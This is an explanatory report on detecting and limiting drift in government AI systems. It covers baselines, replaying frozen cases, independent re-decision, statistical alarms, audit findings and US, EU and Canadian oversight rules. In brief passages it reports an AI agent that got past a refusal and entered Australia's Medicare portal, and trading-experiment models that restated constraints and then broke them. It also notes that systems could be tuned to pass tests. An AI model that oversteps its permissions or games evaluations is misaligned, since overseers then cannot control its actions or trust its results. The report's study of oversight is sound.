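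An unread report is not enough to show forum drift. Legislators who rely on fire alarms can reasonably leave routine reports unread, but they have to respond when an alarm goes off. The departments behind Robodebt kept the scheme running despite warnings from the tribunal and lawyers. One plausible reason is that an overseer may share the delegate's interest in good news, as when a minister has promised savings and gains little by asking whether the debts behind them are real.

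Most forums are delegates themselves. A parliamentary committee, for example, examines a ministry on behalf of parliament and ultimately of voters. If the committee stops asking questions, it departs from its own mandate and lets the ministry depart further from the ministry's mandate.

### Early gains and later dependence

A principal may also stop checking because the system appears to work. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, describe a possible "failure by success". A government adopts AI for routine work, sees service improve, and extends the system to more tasks. As the government relies on the system more, it loses staff who know how to do the work without AI. By the time anyone discovers a fault, taking the work back may be too expensive.

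Joan's department would face this problem if it discovered that its AI agent had been leaving out relatives' letters. The department handles 1,000 claims a week, and reading each file in full takes two hours. Reading them all would take 2,000 hours, or about 56 caseworkers working 36 hours each. If the department has kept only 20 caseworkers, they can read 360 files a week. It would still have to let the agent prepare the other 640, even if it knew what the agent was doing wrong.

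Wuttke and colleagues tested how the British public might react to such risks. They recruited 1,201 people through an online panel, matched to the UK population by sex, age and political affiliation, and analysed answers from 1,198. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, on taxes, welfare benefits and bail. In some descriptions humans did the work, and in others AI did it with clear benefits. The rest described the same benefits but added one of three risks: the government could no longer manage without AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

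Describing only the benefits of AI raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also increased people's sense that they were losing control by 0.36 points on a seven-point scale. When the description included a risk, trust fell below its level for human-run services. The sense of lost control rose from 4.14 for human-run services to between 5.36 and 5.43, depending on the risk, and 66% to 71% of respondents wanted the state to use less AI.

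The experiment measured citizens' attitudes. It did not measure drift or follow a government as it became dependent on AI, and reading a paragraph about a future risk is different from living with it for years. Still, the trust result is a reason for caution. If an efficient service makes people trust the government more, a minister who judges an AI system by public satisfaction may see no reason to check it, even as her department loses the staff who could do so.

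### Leaders who approve a prepared draft

In *The Chancellor Trap*, Niu (2026) argues that leaders can keep the formal right to decide while losing the practical ability to do so. An intermediary selects the information they see and drafts the decisions they sign. Leaders can approve a draft with a signature, but to reject it they must go back to the records and start again.

In 1380 China's first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to concentrate power in his own hands, but no emperor could read everything that arrived from the provinces. Later, grand secretaries began attaching a slip with a proposed reply to each document. The emperor could write his own answer in red ink, but he usually accepted the draft. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who carried documents gained power by deciding which reports reached the emperor first.

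Niu thinks AI systems can fill both roles. Many of them answer a question by retrieving the few documents that most closely match it and drafting a reply from those alone. Suppose a minister asks why claimants are unhappy with delays, and the system retrieves the 20 closest matches from 2,000 complaints. Complaints that relatives' letters were ignored don't mention delay, so they are unlikely to be among the 20. The minister approves a plan to speed up decisions, which leaves caseworkers even less time to read the letters.

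A caseworker who accepts an AI agent's summary makes a similar mistake, but his manager can recheck the file. Fewer people can recheck what a minister has read. The problem can also arise without AI, as it did when officials wrote the one-sided Robodebt briefings.

Niu also tests a related claim, that administrations with more digital services may deal with AI failures internally, so fewer become public. The test uses yearly data on ten advanced industrial democracies from 2016 to 2024. It compares each country's score on a United Nations index of online public services with whether the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, recorded any incident there the following year. It also compares each country with itself over time, to remove the effect of fixed national differences.

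A 0.1 rise in the index, which runs from 0 to 1, was associated with a fall of about 10 percentage points in the chance of a recorded incident. The estimate is imprecise and significant only at the 10% level. A different model gave a result significant at the 5% level, but it could use only six of the ten countries. The index did not predict the number of incidents per million people.

If a country has no recorded failures, incident counts cannot show whether its administration hid them, fixed them before anyone noticed or had none. Niu acknowledges that the data cannot rule out that governments that are more digital are simply safer. The database also depends on press attention and includes failures by private companies, which may have little to do with a government's online services. The panel has no data on what leaders read before they sign, so it does not test whether they approve drafts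 without checking them.

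## What evidence reveals drift

Suppose an official in Joan Pritchard's department suspects that the AI agent's summaries used to mention relatives' letters more often. If nobody kept the early summaries or the instructions used to produce them, the official can check this only against caseworkers' memories.

### What to record at authorisation

The baseline has to cover both what the principal approved and how the system behaved at the time. For Joan's benefit, it would include:

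- the purpose in the statute's own words, with the name of whoever approved the ministry's reading of it;
- the limits on what the AI agent may open, request and change, and which claims it may handle;
- the exact versions of the model, the search tool and the filters;
- the full text of the prompts;
- every threshold and default, such as 16 bad days, or refusal when no form arrives;
- a set of reference cases, which are real files that experienced officials have already decided;
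- the system's output on each reference case.

Officials should decide the reference cases from the whole file and the statute before they see what the system recommends. If the department stored the system's first answers as the correct ones, later tests would show only whether the system still behaved as it did in its first month. They would not reveal faults it already had then.

Ordinary staff decisions are an unsafe reference for detecting drift, because staff can be wrong themselves. Castanet's *AI experts say CRA must fix human responses before pursuing AI* reports that an audit of the Canada Revenue Agency found staff gave accurate answers to fewer than one in five callers about personal income tax. The agency's scripted chatbot was right about a third of the time. If the agency had used its usual telephone answers as the reference, it would have marked many correct replies as departures.

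A random sample of files may include few of the cases most likely to go wrong, so Joan's department would need to add some deliberately, such as files with handwritten letters, missing forms, or 15 or 16 bad days. It should also withhold some of these files from the supplier, who could otherwise adjust the system to pass the test.

### Why the baseline must stay fixed

Suppose 2% of the department's decisions fall outside the mandate when the system starts, and that the rate rises by 0.2 percentage points a month. After two years it is

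2% + 24 × 0.2 = 6.8%.

A manager who compares each month with the last has to detect a rise of 0.2 percentage points, which is less than one extra case in 400. Chance alone would usually move the figure further than that. A comparison with the average of the previous 12 months shows a larger rise, but still only 1.3 points, because that average already includes most of the increase. A comparison with the original 2% shows a rise of 4.8 points.

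The same thing can happen with supplier updates. If the department accepts each new model because it performs within one point of the old one, five updates could lower performance by five points without any of them failing the test.

A baseline should change when the mandate does. If the legislature amends the statute, officials have to decide the affected reference cases again and record who authorised the new answers. They should also keep the old baseline, since it is still the right standard for claims decided under the old law.

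### Replaying frozen cases

In a replay, the department runs the reference cases through the current system and compares the results with the stored ones. The files have not changed, so any difference comes from the system or from chance. Language models can produce different text from identical input, so the department needs to run each file several times at authorisation. Suppose the agent mentioned the sister's letter in 18 of 20 summaries of Joan's file then and mentions it in 7 of 20 now. Chance alone would rarely produce a fall that large.

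The department can then change one component at a time to find the source of the change. It might run the new model with the old prompt, or put back the old search tool. This works only while the old components are available. If the supplier has withdrawn the earlier model, the stored outputs will still show that something changed, but may not show which component was responsible.

A replay that starts each file with an empty record will miss goal drift. Some reference cases should therefore be long case histories, and the agent should handle each one twice, with and without its previous entries. If the agent uses the sister's letter when it starts afresh but disregards the letter when it continues from 20 earlier entries, those entries are the likely cause.

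Replaying frozen files can't show that claimants now send different evidence or that caseworkers have stopped reading it. If the replay matches the baseline but live decisions have become worse, the cause is probably a change in the cases or in how the office handles them.

### Deciding live cases again

The department can catch those changes by having some claims decided again independently. Each month it draws a random sample of finished claims, and an experienced official decides each one again from the full file. She must not see the AI agent's summary or the first decision.

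Two careful officials will sometimes disagree about a word like "reliably". The department can measure how often by giving some files to two reviewers. If the two reviewers disagree on 6% of files, a 7% disagreement between reviewers and caseworkers is little evidence of a problem. Someone also has to examine each disagreement and count the original decision as a departure only if it fits no fair reading of the statute.

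Reviewers' instructions affect what they can find. A reviewer who follows the ministry's guidance will leave out the sister's letter too, and her agreement with the caseworker will look reassuring. To detect an interpretation shift, some reviewers have to work from the Act, perhaps with help from a lawyer outside the department. Similarly, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires scheduled monitoring of outcomes, partly to verify that they comply with the legislation behind the programme. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, amendments in June 2025 strengthened the directive's testing and monitoring provisions.

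Reviewers should also use the original letters, not the numbers that staff took from them. Otherwise they will not notice when a caseworker has read "14 to 18" and entered 16. The letters may not show that a new drug has made bad days milder, so reviewers also have to ask some claimants how they are managing.

### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers decide 300 random claims again and find no departures. If the true departure rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. Setting it equal to 5% gives a p of about 1%. At 95% confidence, then, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. The general shortcut, known as the rule of three, is

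highest plausible rate ≈ 3 / number of clean cases.

In a department that decides 1,000 claims a week, a rate of 1% means about 520 departures a year. Ruling out anything above 0.1% would take 3,000 clean cases. The rule also assumes that reviewers notice every departure. If they catch only half, the true rate could be as high as about 2% even after 300 clean cases.

A clean overall sample is much weaker evidence about a small group. If one claim in ten contains a relative's letter, only about 30 of the 300 files will have one, and the department can't rule out a departure rate of nearly 10% among people in Joan's position. To rule that out, it would have to sample those files separately, in larger numbers.

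### An index that misses a doubling

Re-decision takes hours of skilled work, so departments may prefer a statistic that a computer can produce from data they already hold. A common one is the population stability index, which banks use to check credit-scoring models. It divides cases into categories and compares each category's share now (actual) with its share at the baseline (expected):

index = sum of (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected).

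Analysts customarily treat a value below 0.1 as little change and a value above 0.25 as a large change. Suppose the system used to flag 10% of claims for a fraud check and now flags 20%.

| Category | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 10% | 20% | 0.10 × ln(2) ≈ 0.069 |
| Not flagged | 90% | 80% | −0.10 × ln(0.889) ≈ 0.012 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.081 |

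The index stays below the alarm threshold even though the number of flags has doubled. With 1,000 claims a week, an extra 100 people face a fraud check each week, an increase about ten times the usual chance variation. The index doesn't depend on the number of cases, so it is 0.08 whether the department has 100 claims or 100,000. It is even less sensitive to changes in rare outcomes, and a rise from 2% to 4% gives only 0.014.

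It is a reasonable way to notice that the overall mix of incoming claims has changed. But the department should directly track the rate of any outcome that can hurt people. It also needs to check which claims are flagged, because the system could keep flagging 10% of claims while choosing the wrong ones.

### Adding up small excesses

Suppose reviewers decide 400 random claims again each month, and the baseline departure rate is 2%. The monthly figure has a standard deviation of

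√(0.02 × 0.98 / 400) = 0.7 percentage points.

A common alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the baseline, or about 4.1% in this case. If the rate doubled to 4% and every monthly figure was exactly 4%, the alarm would never go off.

A cumulative-sum chart adds up the excess from one month to the next:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − baseline − allowance).

Here x(t) is this month's departure rate and S(t) is the running score, which starts at zero. The allowance is the excess the department is willing to attribute to chance. The score can't fall below zero, so a run of good months doesn't offset later bad ones. With an allowance of one point, a month at 4% adds 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 point. If the alarm is set at 3 points, three such months trigger it.

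When the true rate doubles from 2% to 4%, actual monthly results vary around 4%. Each month has about a 43% chance of exceeding 4.1%, so the simple limit triggers an alarm after 2.3 months on average. The cumulative chart typically takes about three months, but its average is closer to four because some runs last much longer. This version of the chart therefore detects the doubling more slowly, but it gives the department fewer false alarms. A smaller allowance gives a better balance between speed and false alarms.

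| Method | Average wait if the true rate is 3% | Average wait if it is 4% | False alarms at a true 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single month above 4.1% | 10 months | 2.3 months | About one in 25 years |
| Cumulative, allowance 1 point, alarm at 3 | About 22 months | Nearly 4 months | Less than one in 1,000 years |
| Cumulative, allowance 0.5 points, alarm at 3 | 6 to 7 months | About 2.5 months | About one in 90 years |

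(The waits for the cumulative charts are approximate.) One false alarm in 25 years would be tolerable, but a ministry that kept a separate chart for each of 100 offices would get one about every three months. Staff who investigate false alarms that often may stop taking alarms seriously.

*Statement 38* from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency requires agencies to monitor performance and "AI drift" against metrics they defined in advance. The choice of metric and alarm matters because a department could satisfy such a rule by tracking the stability index and still miss the doubling in flags.

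### Logs and overrides

A log can record which pages the AI agent opened, what it searched for and how long a caseworker spent in the file. If caseworkers opened the full file for 60% of claims in the first month and 10% a year later, their practice has changed, whether or not the software has. But a caseworker may open a file without reading it, and a log of the agent's actions does not establish why it left a letter out. The agent's own explanation is weak evidence, as the trading experiments showed.

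*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-day workshop where 30 experts considered this kind of record. The paper points out that another company in the chain may hold the logs an overseer needs, and that documentation tends to fall out of date as a system changes. A detailed log is also a form of surveillance. The log for Joan's claim would contain her medical history, giving the department another copy to protect. Jenkins and colleagues suggest layered records, in which different people can open different parts, and separate retention rules for routine data and for evidence that regulators may need. These are untested proposals for research. Records also don't guarantee prompt discovery. OpenAI took almost eight weeks to notice that its agent had entered the Medicare portal.

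Override counts are much more useful alongside re-decision. Suppose caseworkers reject 50 of 1,000 recommendations. Reviewers decide all 50 cases again, along with a random 100 of the 950 that caseworkers accepted, and find that 40 of the rejected recommendations and four of the 100 accepted ones were wrong. Four per cent of 950 is 38, so the system made about 78 wrong recommendations and staff caught 40, or roughly half. The sample includes only 100 accepted cases, so the share caught could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 80%, but the department couldn't have made even this rough estimate from the 5% override rate alone.

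### Appeals and the people who never appeal

Appeals have an advantage over internal checks because someone outside the department decides them, often with evidence that nobody had considered. But they are a poor measure of how often a department goes wrong. Suppose one office wrongly refuses 50 claims a month, and 40% of those claimants appeal and win. Another wrongly refuses 200, but only 10% appeal and win. Both offices lose 20 appeals. An office's wrong refusals could therefore quadruple while the number of appeals it lost stayed the same.

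The share of refused claimants who appeal can change for reasons such as a longer form, a vaguer refusal letter or the closure of a local advice centre. Illness can also prevent an appeal, so the people a sickness benefit exists for may be the least likely to challenge a refusal. The department can correct for some of this by re-deciding a random sample of refusals that nobody appealed. It can also compare the people who appeal with those who don't, by condition, age and first language, to see which groups' wrongful refusals the appeal figures leave out.

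The reasons for a successful appeal may be more informative than the number of successes. For example, the tribunal's reasons for setting aside individual Robodebt debts applied to every debt based on averaging, so officials should have looked for all the similar cases after one such ruling. If Joan won because the caseworker had ignored her sister's letter, the department could search its files for other refusals where the summary left out a relative's letter.

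Staff complaints can arrive before appeals, which may take months to reach a hearing. But staff are unlikely to report a change that makes their work easier, and they can't report an omission they never see.

### What public auditors found

Public auditors have mostly examined whether agencies keep the records and run the checks that would reveal drift, and have seldom measured drift itself. An agency without a baseline would struggle to tell whether a system has departed from its mandate, but the lack of a baseline doesn't show that the system has.

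In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit described a minister who had no information on the quality of an algorithm and referred the auditors to the supplier. It recommended documentation showing whether an algorithm "is and remains fit for purpose". The following year it tested nine government algorithms against basic requirements, and three met them all (*An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government*, 2022). Two of the organisations that failed had outsourced their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. One of these, the National Office for Identity Data, could not check for itself whether its software judged passport photographs correctly. Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data, which would make an unauthorised change hard to trace.

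The auditors chose the nine partly for their risk, so the result does not mean that two thirds of Dutch government algorithms would fail. Systems also did not fail just because they were complex or important. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists a system that decides whether people are medically fit to drive among those that passed. The systems that failed included one for predicting crime, which the police had not checked for bias. The auditors called the police response to their findings particularly worrying. NL Times reported in February 2026 that the police had discontinued the system.

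The Netherlands Court of Audit conducted a wider survey for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), covering 70 organisations and 433 AI systems, of which 167 were still experimental. It concluded that the government did not know whether many of the 433 systems worked as intended. The organisations had not weighed the risks of more than half the systems against the opportunities.

Australia had a similar gap. *AI governance in government*, by the law firm Mallesons, cites the Australian National Audit Office's finding that 56 public bodies used AI in 2023–24. Of these, 36 had a policy for governing it, but only 15 had a policy for checking that the governance worked. The auditor first examined the tax office, in *Governance of Artificial Intelligence at the Australian Taxation Office* (2025), and then the health department.

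The health department case, which ANAO published in 2026, comes closest to the problem in Joan's office. From July 2024 to December 2025, the department used an AI model, along with other models, to flag doctors and other health providers who might be making false claims on Medicare. It kept versions of its code and a copy of the data from each run, so it could have replayed old cases. But its monitoring was informal and irregular, and relied largely on feedback from users. Before it enforced approval in early 2026, the department put some model changes into use without technical approval or testing, and some managers gave their approval only verbally.

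By August 2025 the AI model had flagged 597 matters. Staff had reviewed 82 and judged 18 of those flags (22%) correct. If the 82 were a random sample, the share of correct flags among all 597 would probably be between 14% and 32%. If staff had reviewed the most suspicious matters first, it would be lower. The 22% does not measure how much fraud the model missed. In December 2025 the department replaced the model with a simpler statistical one, mainly because staff could not keep up with the flags. It did not document the switch or compare how well the two models worked. Someone who later noticed fewer flags could easily have mistaken the change of model for a change in doctors' behaviour.

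A test can make a poor baseline even when every system gets the same cases. Ontario's procurement agency gave every company bidding to supply AI note-taking software for doctors the same two recordings of simulated appointments. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) found errors in the notes from all 20 approved systems. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed, and 17 left out key details of the patient's mental health in at least one of the two notes. Accuracy counted for only 4% of the score, with no minimum, so a system could have scored zero on it and still won approval.

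The companies also processed the recordings themselves, out of the evaluators' sight. They signed statements that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor observed that they could have processed a recording several times. If a company submitted its best attempt, the results of a later test under ordinary conditions would look worse even if the software had not changed.

The same audit examined a face-recognition service for proving identity online. The supplier had run one of its tests on 214 people, a sample it said in its own report was too small. The ministry had no plan to monitor bias after launch. A perfectly representative sample of that size would include about 11 people from a group making up 5% of the population. Even if the system recognised all 11, its true failure rate for that group could be as high as 24%.

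In the United States, the Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact AI uses from the 225 on the Internal Revenue Service's list. Staff said they had checked the quality of the data for all five. FedScoop's *Data documentation for IRS’s AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* reports that four had no testing documentation. Two had no documented impact assessment either, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation*. The checks may well have been sound, but without a record of them, nobody can compare them with next year's results. At the Pentagon, three respondents in a Government Accountability Office survey of ten AI projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the outputs, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*.

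### Matching causes to evidence

A fall in the number of summaries that mention relatives' letters could have almost any of the causes described in the earlier sections. Most measures, taken alone, are consistent with several causes, but combining them narrows the possibilities. The table assumes that the department has kept its original baseline and a record of every approval.

| Possible cause | Evidence that supports it | Evidence that points to a rival explanation |
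|---|---|---|
| The supplier changed the model, prompt or search tool | Replay results change, and return to the baseline when the old component is put back | Replay matches the baseline, so the claims or the staff have probably changed |
| Retraining on skewed records, or a feedback loop | Results worsen after retraining, and random checks find as many errors in groups the system rarely flags | Random checks confirm that the flagged groups really do have more errors |
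| Goal drift within a long case | The agent handles a case correctly from an empty record but wrongly from its full history | It makes the same mistake from an empty record, which suggests a fault in the model or the instructions |
| Different claims are arriving | Replay is unchanged, the mix of claims has shifted, and accuracy within each type is steady | Accuracy has fallen within each type |
| The same facts now mean something else | Replay and the mix are unchanged, but fresh information from claimants contradicts the old reference decisions | Fresh information supports the reference decisions |
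| Officials have stopped checking | Recommendations are as accurate as before, but staff catch fewer of the wrong ones and open fewer files | Staff open more files when the quota falls, which suggests a lack of time and not excessive trust |
| Officials have gone back to old habits | Overrides rise, and reviewers find that most of the rejected recommendations were right | Reviewers find that most were wrong, so the system has got worse and staff have noticed |
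| Staff have learned what moves the score | Entries bunch just above the threshold, and the original letters do not support them | The letters support the entries, so claimants' conditions may have changed |
| Interpretation shift | Staff, system and guidance agree with one another, but reviewers working from the statute do not | Reviewers find that the decisions fit a fair reading of the statute |
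| The principal approved a change | A dated approval from someone entitled to give it came before the change | The approval is missing, came afterwards or exceeded the approver's powers |
| Overseers have stopped checking | Warnings continue to arrive, but questions and corrections become rarer | Independent re-decision finds fewer departures, so there is less to correct |

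## Controls that limit drift and what they cost

A department can act against drift before an AI system goes into use, while officials are using it, or after something has gone wrong. Each control takes some of the time the department hoped to save. The evidence for these controls comes mostly from older government systems, laboratory experiments and argument, because nobody appears to have tested them in an office that uses AI agents.

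### Before deployment

A written mandate is one of the cheapest controls. In Joan Pritchard's department, it would quote the statute's requirement to consider all the evidence, state that this includes relatives' letters, and name the official who approved that interpretation. Stronger wording reduced drift in the trading experiments, although Kruthof's models could restate a constraint and still break it. Writing the mandate mainly takes the time of lawyers and policy officials, who will have to argue over words that legislators left vague. Peterson warns that insiders can also learn from precise rules what will pass review.

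Narrow permissions limit the damage when instructions fail. They work best when software outside the model enforces them, so that an agent without permission to open hospital records can't do so however it interprets its task. Someone still has to test the barrier, because the agent that entered Australia's Medicare portal got past a refusal. Staff also have to take back any work the agent is no longer allowed to do, such as writing to consultants for missing forms. Permissions don't stop an agent from leaving out evidence.

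The third early control is a named official who must approve every change to the model, the prompt, the thresholds and the defaults. Without one, there may be no one responsible for a harmful decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of Indian ration shops that relied on Aadhaar, the national identity system, where no identifiable person was effectively responsible when someone was refused food. A rule requiring approval does little unless someone enforces it, as the unapproved model changes at Australia's health department showed. Software can enforce the rule by blocking any change that has no recorded approval, but then urgent repairs also have to wait for approval.

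### The case for oversight designed in advance

Approving each of an AI agent's actions removes most of the benefit of using one, and reviewing only overall results may reveal harm too late. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that the principal should do much of the supervising in advance, by writing a "normative agenda". The agenda sets out the task's purposes, what the agent may and may not do, what it should weigh when the rules give no answer, and when it must hand a case to a person. The principal later compares the agent's records with the agenda, looks for patterns and revises the text.

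Their example is an AI agent that manages a research leader's correspondence. It declines each meeting for a sensible reason, such as a full diary. Over a week, most of the people it turns away are students who need supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. The research leader would object to this pattern, although no single refusal looks wrong. A benefits agent that sets aside relatives' letters one at a time could produce a similar pattern.

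Baum and colleagues hold that the principal must answer for harm within her role even if she did nothing wrong. She owes the people affected an explanation, and whether she deserves blame is a separate question. An official in that position could not meet this duty just by pointing out that the agent had acted alone.

The argument is philosophical and has not yet been tested in practice. It covers one person supervising one or more agents, and Baum and colleagues say that it needs further work before it extends to institutions or to several principals who share oversight. A ministry is an institution with several principals, so the argument does not yet cover it. The method will also fail if the person in charge has no time to give it regular attention. An agenda and inspection records could satisfy a regulator without changing anything the agent does. An agenda that copied the ministry's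 guidance would also copy the guidance's narrow reading of the statute.

This kind of oversight also has technical requirements. The agent's behaviour has to change when the agenda changes, people have to be able to read its records, and revisions have to take effect promptly. Baum and colleagues think that current systems probably do not meet these conditions. They want governments to delay deployment where high-risk work requires this oversight and a system can't support it, so in their view Joan's department should have waited.

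### During use

Many public bodies supervise software mainly when they approve it. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German civil servants in AI-related roles, three from federal agencies, two from state agencies and one from a municipal agency. In the interviewees' agencies, separate units for data protection, cyber security and accessibility could veto a project. Project teams consulted these units at set points, such as when a project started or began using a new kind of data, and oversight generally ended once a project was approved. Relations between the teams and the units were often adversarial, and some teams cut back their plans before the units saw them.

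Schmitz and colleagues conclude that AI agents make three existing problems worse:

- **Continuous oversight.** An agent produces too many events for a separate unit to consider each one, so the department that uses it has to do some of the supervising.
- **Governance and operations.** Judging an agent's work takes knowledge of both the subject and the software, so compliance staff and caseworkers have to work more closely together.
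- **Coordination between departments.** An agent may use databases that belong to several departments, which have to agree who is responsible for what.

These changes require digital skills and time, and the officials said colleagues outside digital units were short of both. A system may also influence the caseworkers who supervise it while relying on it, so Schmitz and colleagues want to keep some central oversight. The evidence for closer cooperation is that officials who had tried it reported more successful projects. The six officials interviewed were volunteers from a course that Schmitz coordinated, and each interview lasted about half an hour. They described how their agencies governed existing digital projects, so the conclusions about AI agents are partly inference.

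Continuous monitoring doesn't require anyone to watch every action. An agency can run replays and independent re-decisions every month, with suitable statistical tests. These checks mainly take reviewers' reading time, and they limit drift only if someone has the authority to act on the results.

Departments can concentrate attention where mistakes matter most by escalating unclear cases to an official. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends matching the type of oversight to the stakes. People would approve the system's overall terms, monitor its operation, and decide individual cases that exceed a certain value or affect vulnerable people. The difficulty is recognising which cases to escalate. Kilov and colleagues, cited by Baum and colleagues, found that language models do well on moral problems presented neatly but struggle to pick out the relevant features from a mass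 of other material. Joan's department should therefore not rely on the agent to notice when it is unsure. The department could instead flag every file that contains a relative's letter, or a number of bad days close to the threshold.

How well escalation works also depends on how the senior official behaves. At the US immigration agency, supervisors became more likely to overrule releases that went against the risk tool's advice, so requiring their approval made it harder to depart from that advice.

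Reviewers need time that managers can't later fill with more claims. Ben Green, a professor at the Ford School, says human overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025). Protecting review time usually slows decisions more than any other control, because no new claims are decided during it. It also doesn't guarantee good review, because caseworkers still need evidence from outside the system, which Allegheny County's screeners had.

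### After something goes wrong

When a department finds a fault, repairing the system helps only future claimants. Correcting past decisions means finding everyone the fault affected, including people who never complained. Human Services failed to do this when a tribunal set aside individual Robodebt debts. Correction gets people the money they were owed, but its cost rises with every month the fault goes unnoticed. Correction also depends on good records, because a department that has overwritten its old prompts and outputs may have to reopen every file.

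Suspension stops new harm quickly if staff can do the work without the system. A department can limit the disruption by suspending only part of the system. If the fault causes wrongful refusals, for example, the system could continue to prepare awards while officials decide every proposed refusal from the full file. Claimants may still wait longer, which hurts those with no other income.

When principals disagree, an authorisation that lapses unless renewed can return policy to the law instead of leaving drift uncorrected. In the earlier example of bureaucratic drift, an agency moved a benefit's strictness from 4 to 6, and the chamber that preferred 6 stopped the one that preferred 3 from correcting it. Suppose instead that the agency reached 6 through an AI system, and that the system's authorisation lapsed unless both chambers renewed it. If it lapsed, officials would go back to deciding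 at 4. The chamber that prefers 3 would refuse to renew, because 4 suits it better than 6. No other terms would suit both chambers better than 4, so policy would return to 4, the level set in law.

The same veto could end a system that works well, or let one chamber demand something unrelated in exchange for its vote. Renewal can also become routine if the department no longer has enough staff to work without the system, because refusing would then stop the service. No government appears to have published evidence on whether expiry dates reduce drift in AI systems.

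### Current duties in the United States

The main US federal rules on using AI are in M-25-21, a 2025 memorandum from OMB. Its strictest duties apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. OMB presumes that deciding benefit claims is high-impact, whether or not a person oversees the system. Agencies must:

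1. test the system before deployment;
2. complete an impact assessment, with an independent review inside the agency and the signature of the person who accepts the risk;
3. monitor performance and harmful effects, including those caused by changes to the system, its data or its context;
4. train and assess the people who operate it;
5. provide suitable human oversight and accountability;
6. offer people timely human review and, where appropriate, an appeal;
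7. give users and the public a way to comment, where appropriate.

Agencies had 365 days to document these practices and must stop using any high-impact AI that does not comply. Limited pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. The officer can also waive a requirement that would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, but M-25-21 sets no general expiry date for the systems.

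Two of the memorandum's definitions leave gaps. An agency can determine in writing that a system is not a principal basis for its decisions. Joan's department might argue this about its summaries, even though her caseworker read little else. The definition of AI also excludes systems that follow only human-written rules, so it would not cover a scheme like Robodebt.

The deadline passed on 3 April 2026 with mixed results. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes what happened after its reporters contacted 28 agencies:

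| Agency | Position in April 2026 |
|---|---|
| Labor | Reported full compliance, with one high-impact use |
| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed uses, and withdrew or retired four others |
| NASA | Said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory listed monitoring and independent review as unfinished |
| State | Gave no information about appeals for its two remaining high-impact uses |
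| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified one system as not high-impact, and had not met every requirement for another |
| Energy | Reclassified both of its deployed high-impact uses |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Did not respond and had posted no updated inventory |

The withdrawals at Veterans Affairs suggest that requiring agencies to stop using systems that miss a deadline can change what agencies do. However, agencies write the inventories themselves, and a completed monitoring field does not show that the monitoring would detect drift. Reclassifying a system also removes the duties without making it safer.

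### Current duties in Europe and Canada

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between providers, who develop AI systems or put them on the market, and deployers, who use them. Its main duties on drift apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to assess eligibility for essential benefits.

| Article | Who must act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| 14, human oversight | Provider | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it and stop it, in proportion to its risks and autonomy |
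| 26, deployers' duties | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, and suspend it and report if it presents a risk |
| 72, post-market monitoring | Provider | Collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its life |

None of these duties is in force yet. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that legislators have postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028. The earlier date applies to uses such as benefit decisions, and the later one to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

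Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act fits AI agents poorly because it assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after deployment and that each party has a clear role. They also point out that many agents will not count as high-risk. The Act exempts some systems that only prepare material for an official's assessment, but not systems that profile people, so a department and a regulator could disagree about whether the exemption covers a summary like Joan's. Baum and colleagues are more hopeful about Article 14, which they think a department could satisfy partly through oversight designed in advance. They do not settle whether a deployer that writes its own terms for an agent modifies the system enough to take on a provider's duties.

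Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to systems that follow written rules as well as systems that learn from data, so it would cover a federal scheme like Robodebt. It sorts systems into four levels by their likely impact and increases the duties with each level. In the 2021 version, a human had to make the final decision at the top two levels.

### Green's objection to human oversight

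Green (2021) argues that rules of this kind can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, he surveys 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies then make faulty or controversial systems look acceptable and let agencies and suppliers avoid responsibility for the harm. If Joan complained, her department could reply that a caseworker had made the decision.

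One of Green's experiments supports the first part of the argument. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes how Green and Chen gave participants pretrial case files in 2019, some with a risk score and some without. The score did not make participants' decisions more accurate, and in some conditions it widened the racial disparity in those decisions.

Green would make institutions responsible instead. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed human oversight works. It could adopt the system only after democratic public review and approval. This would delay useful systems as well as harmful ones. Both stages come before adoption, so an agency would have to repeat them to catch drift that began later.

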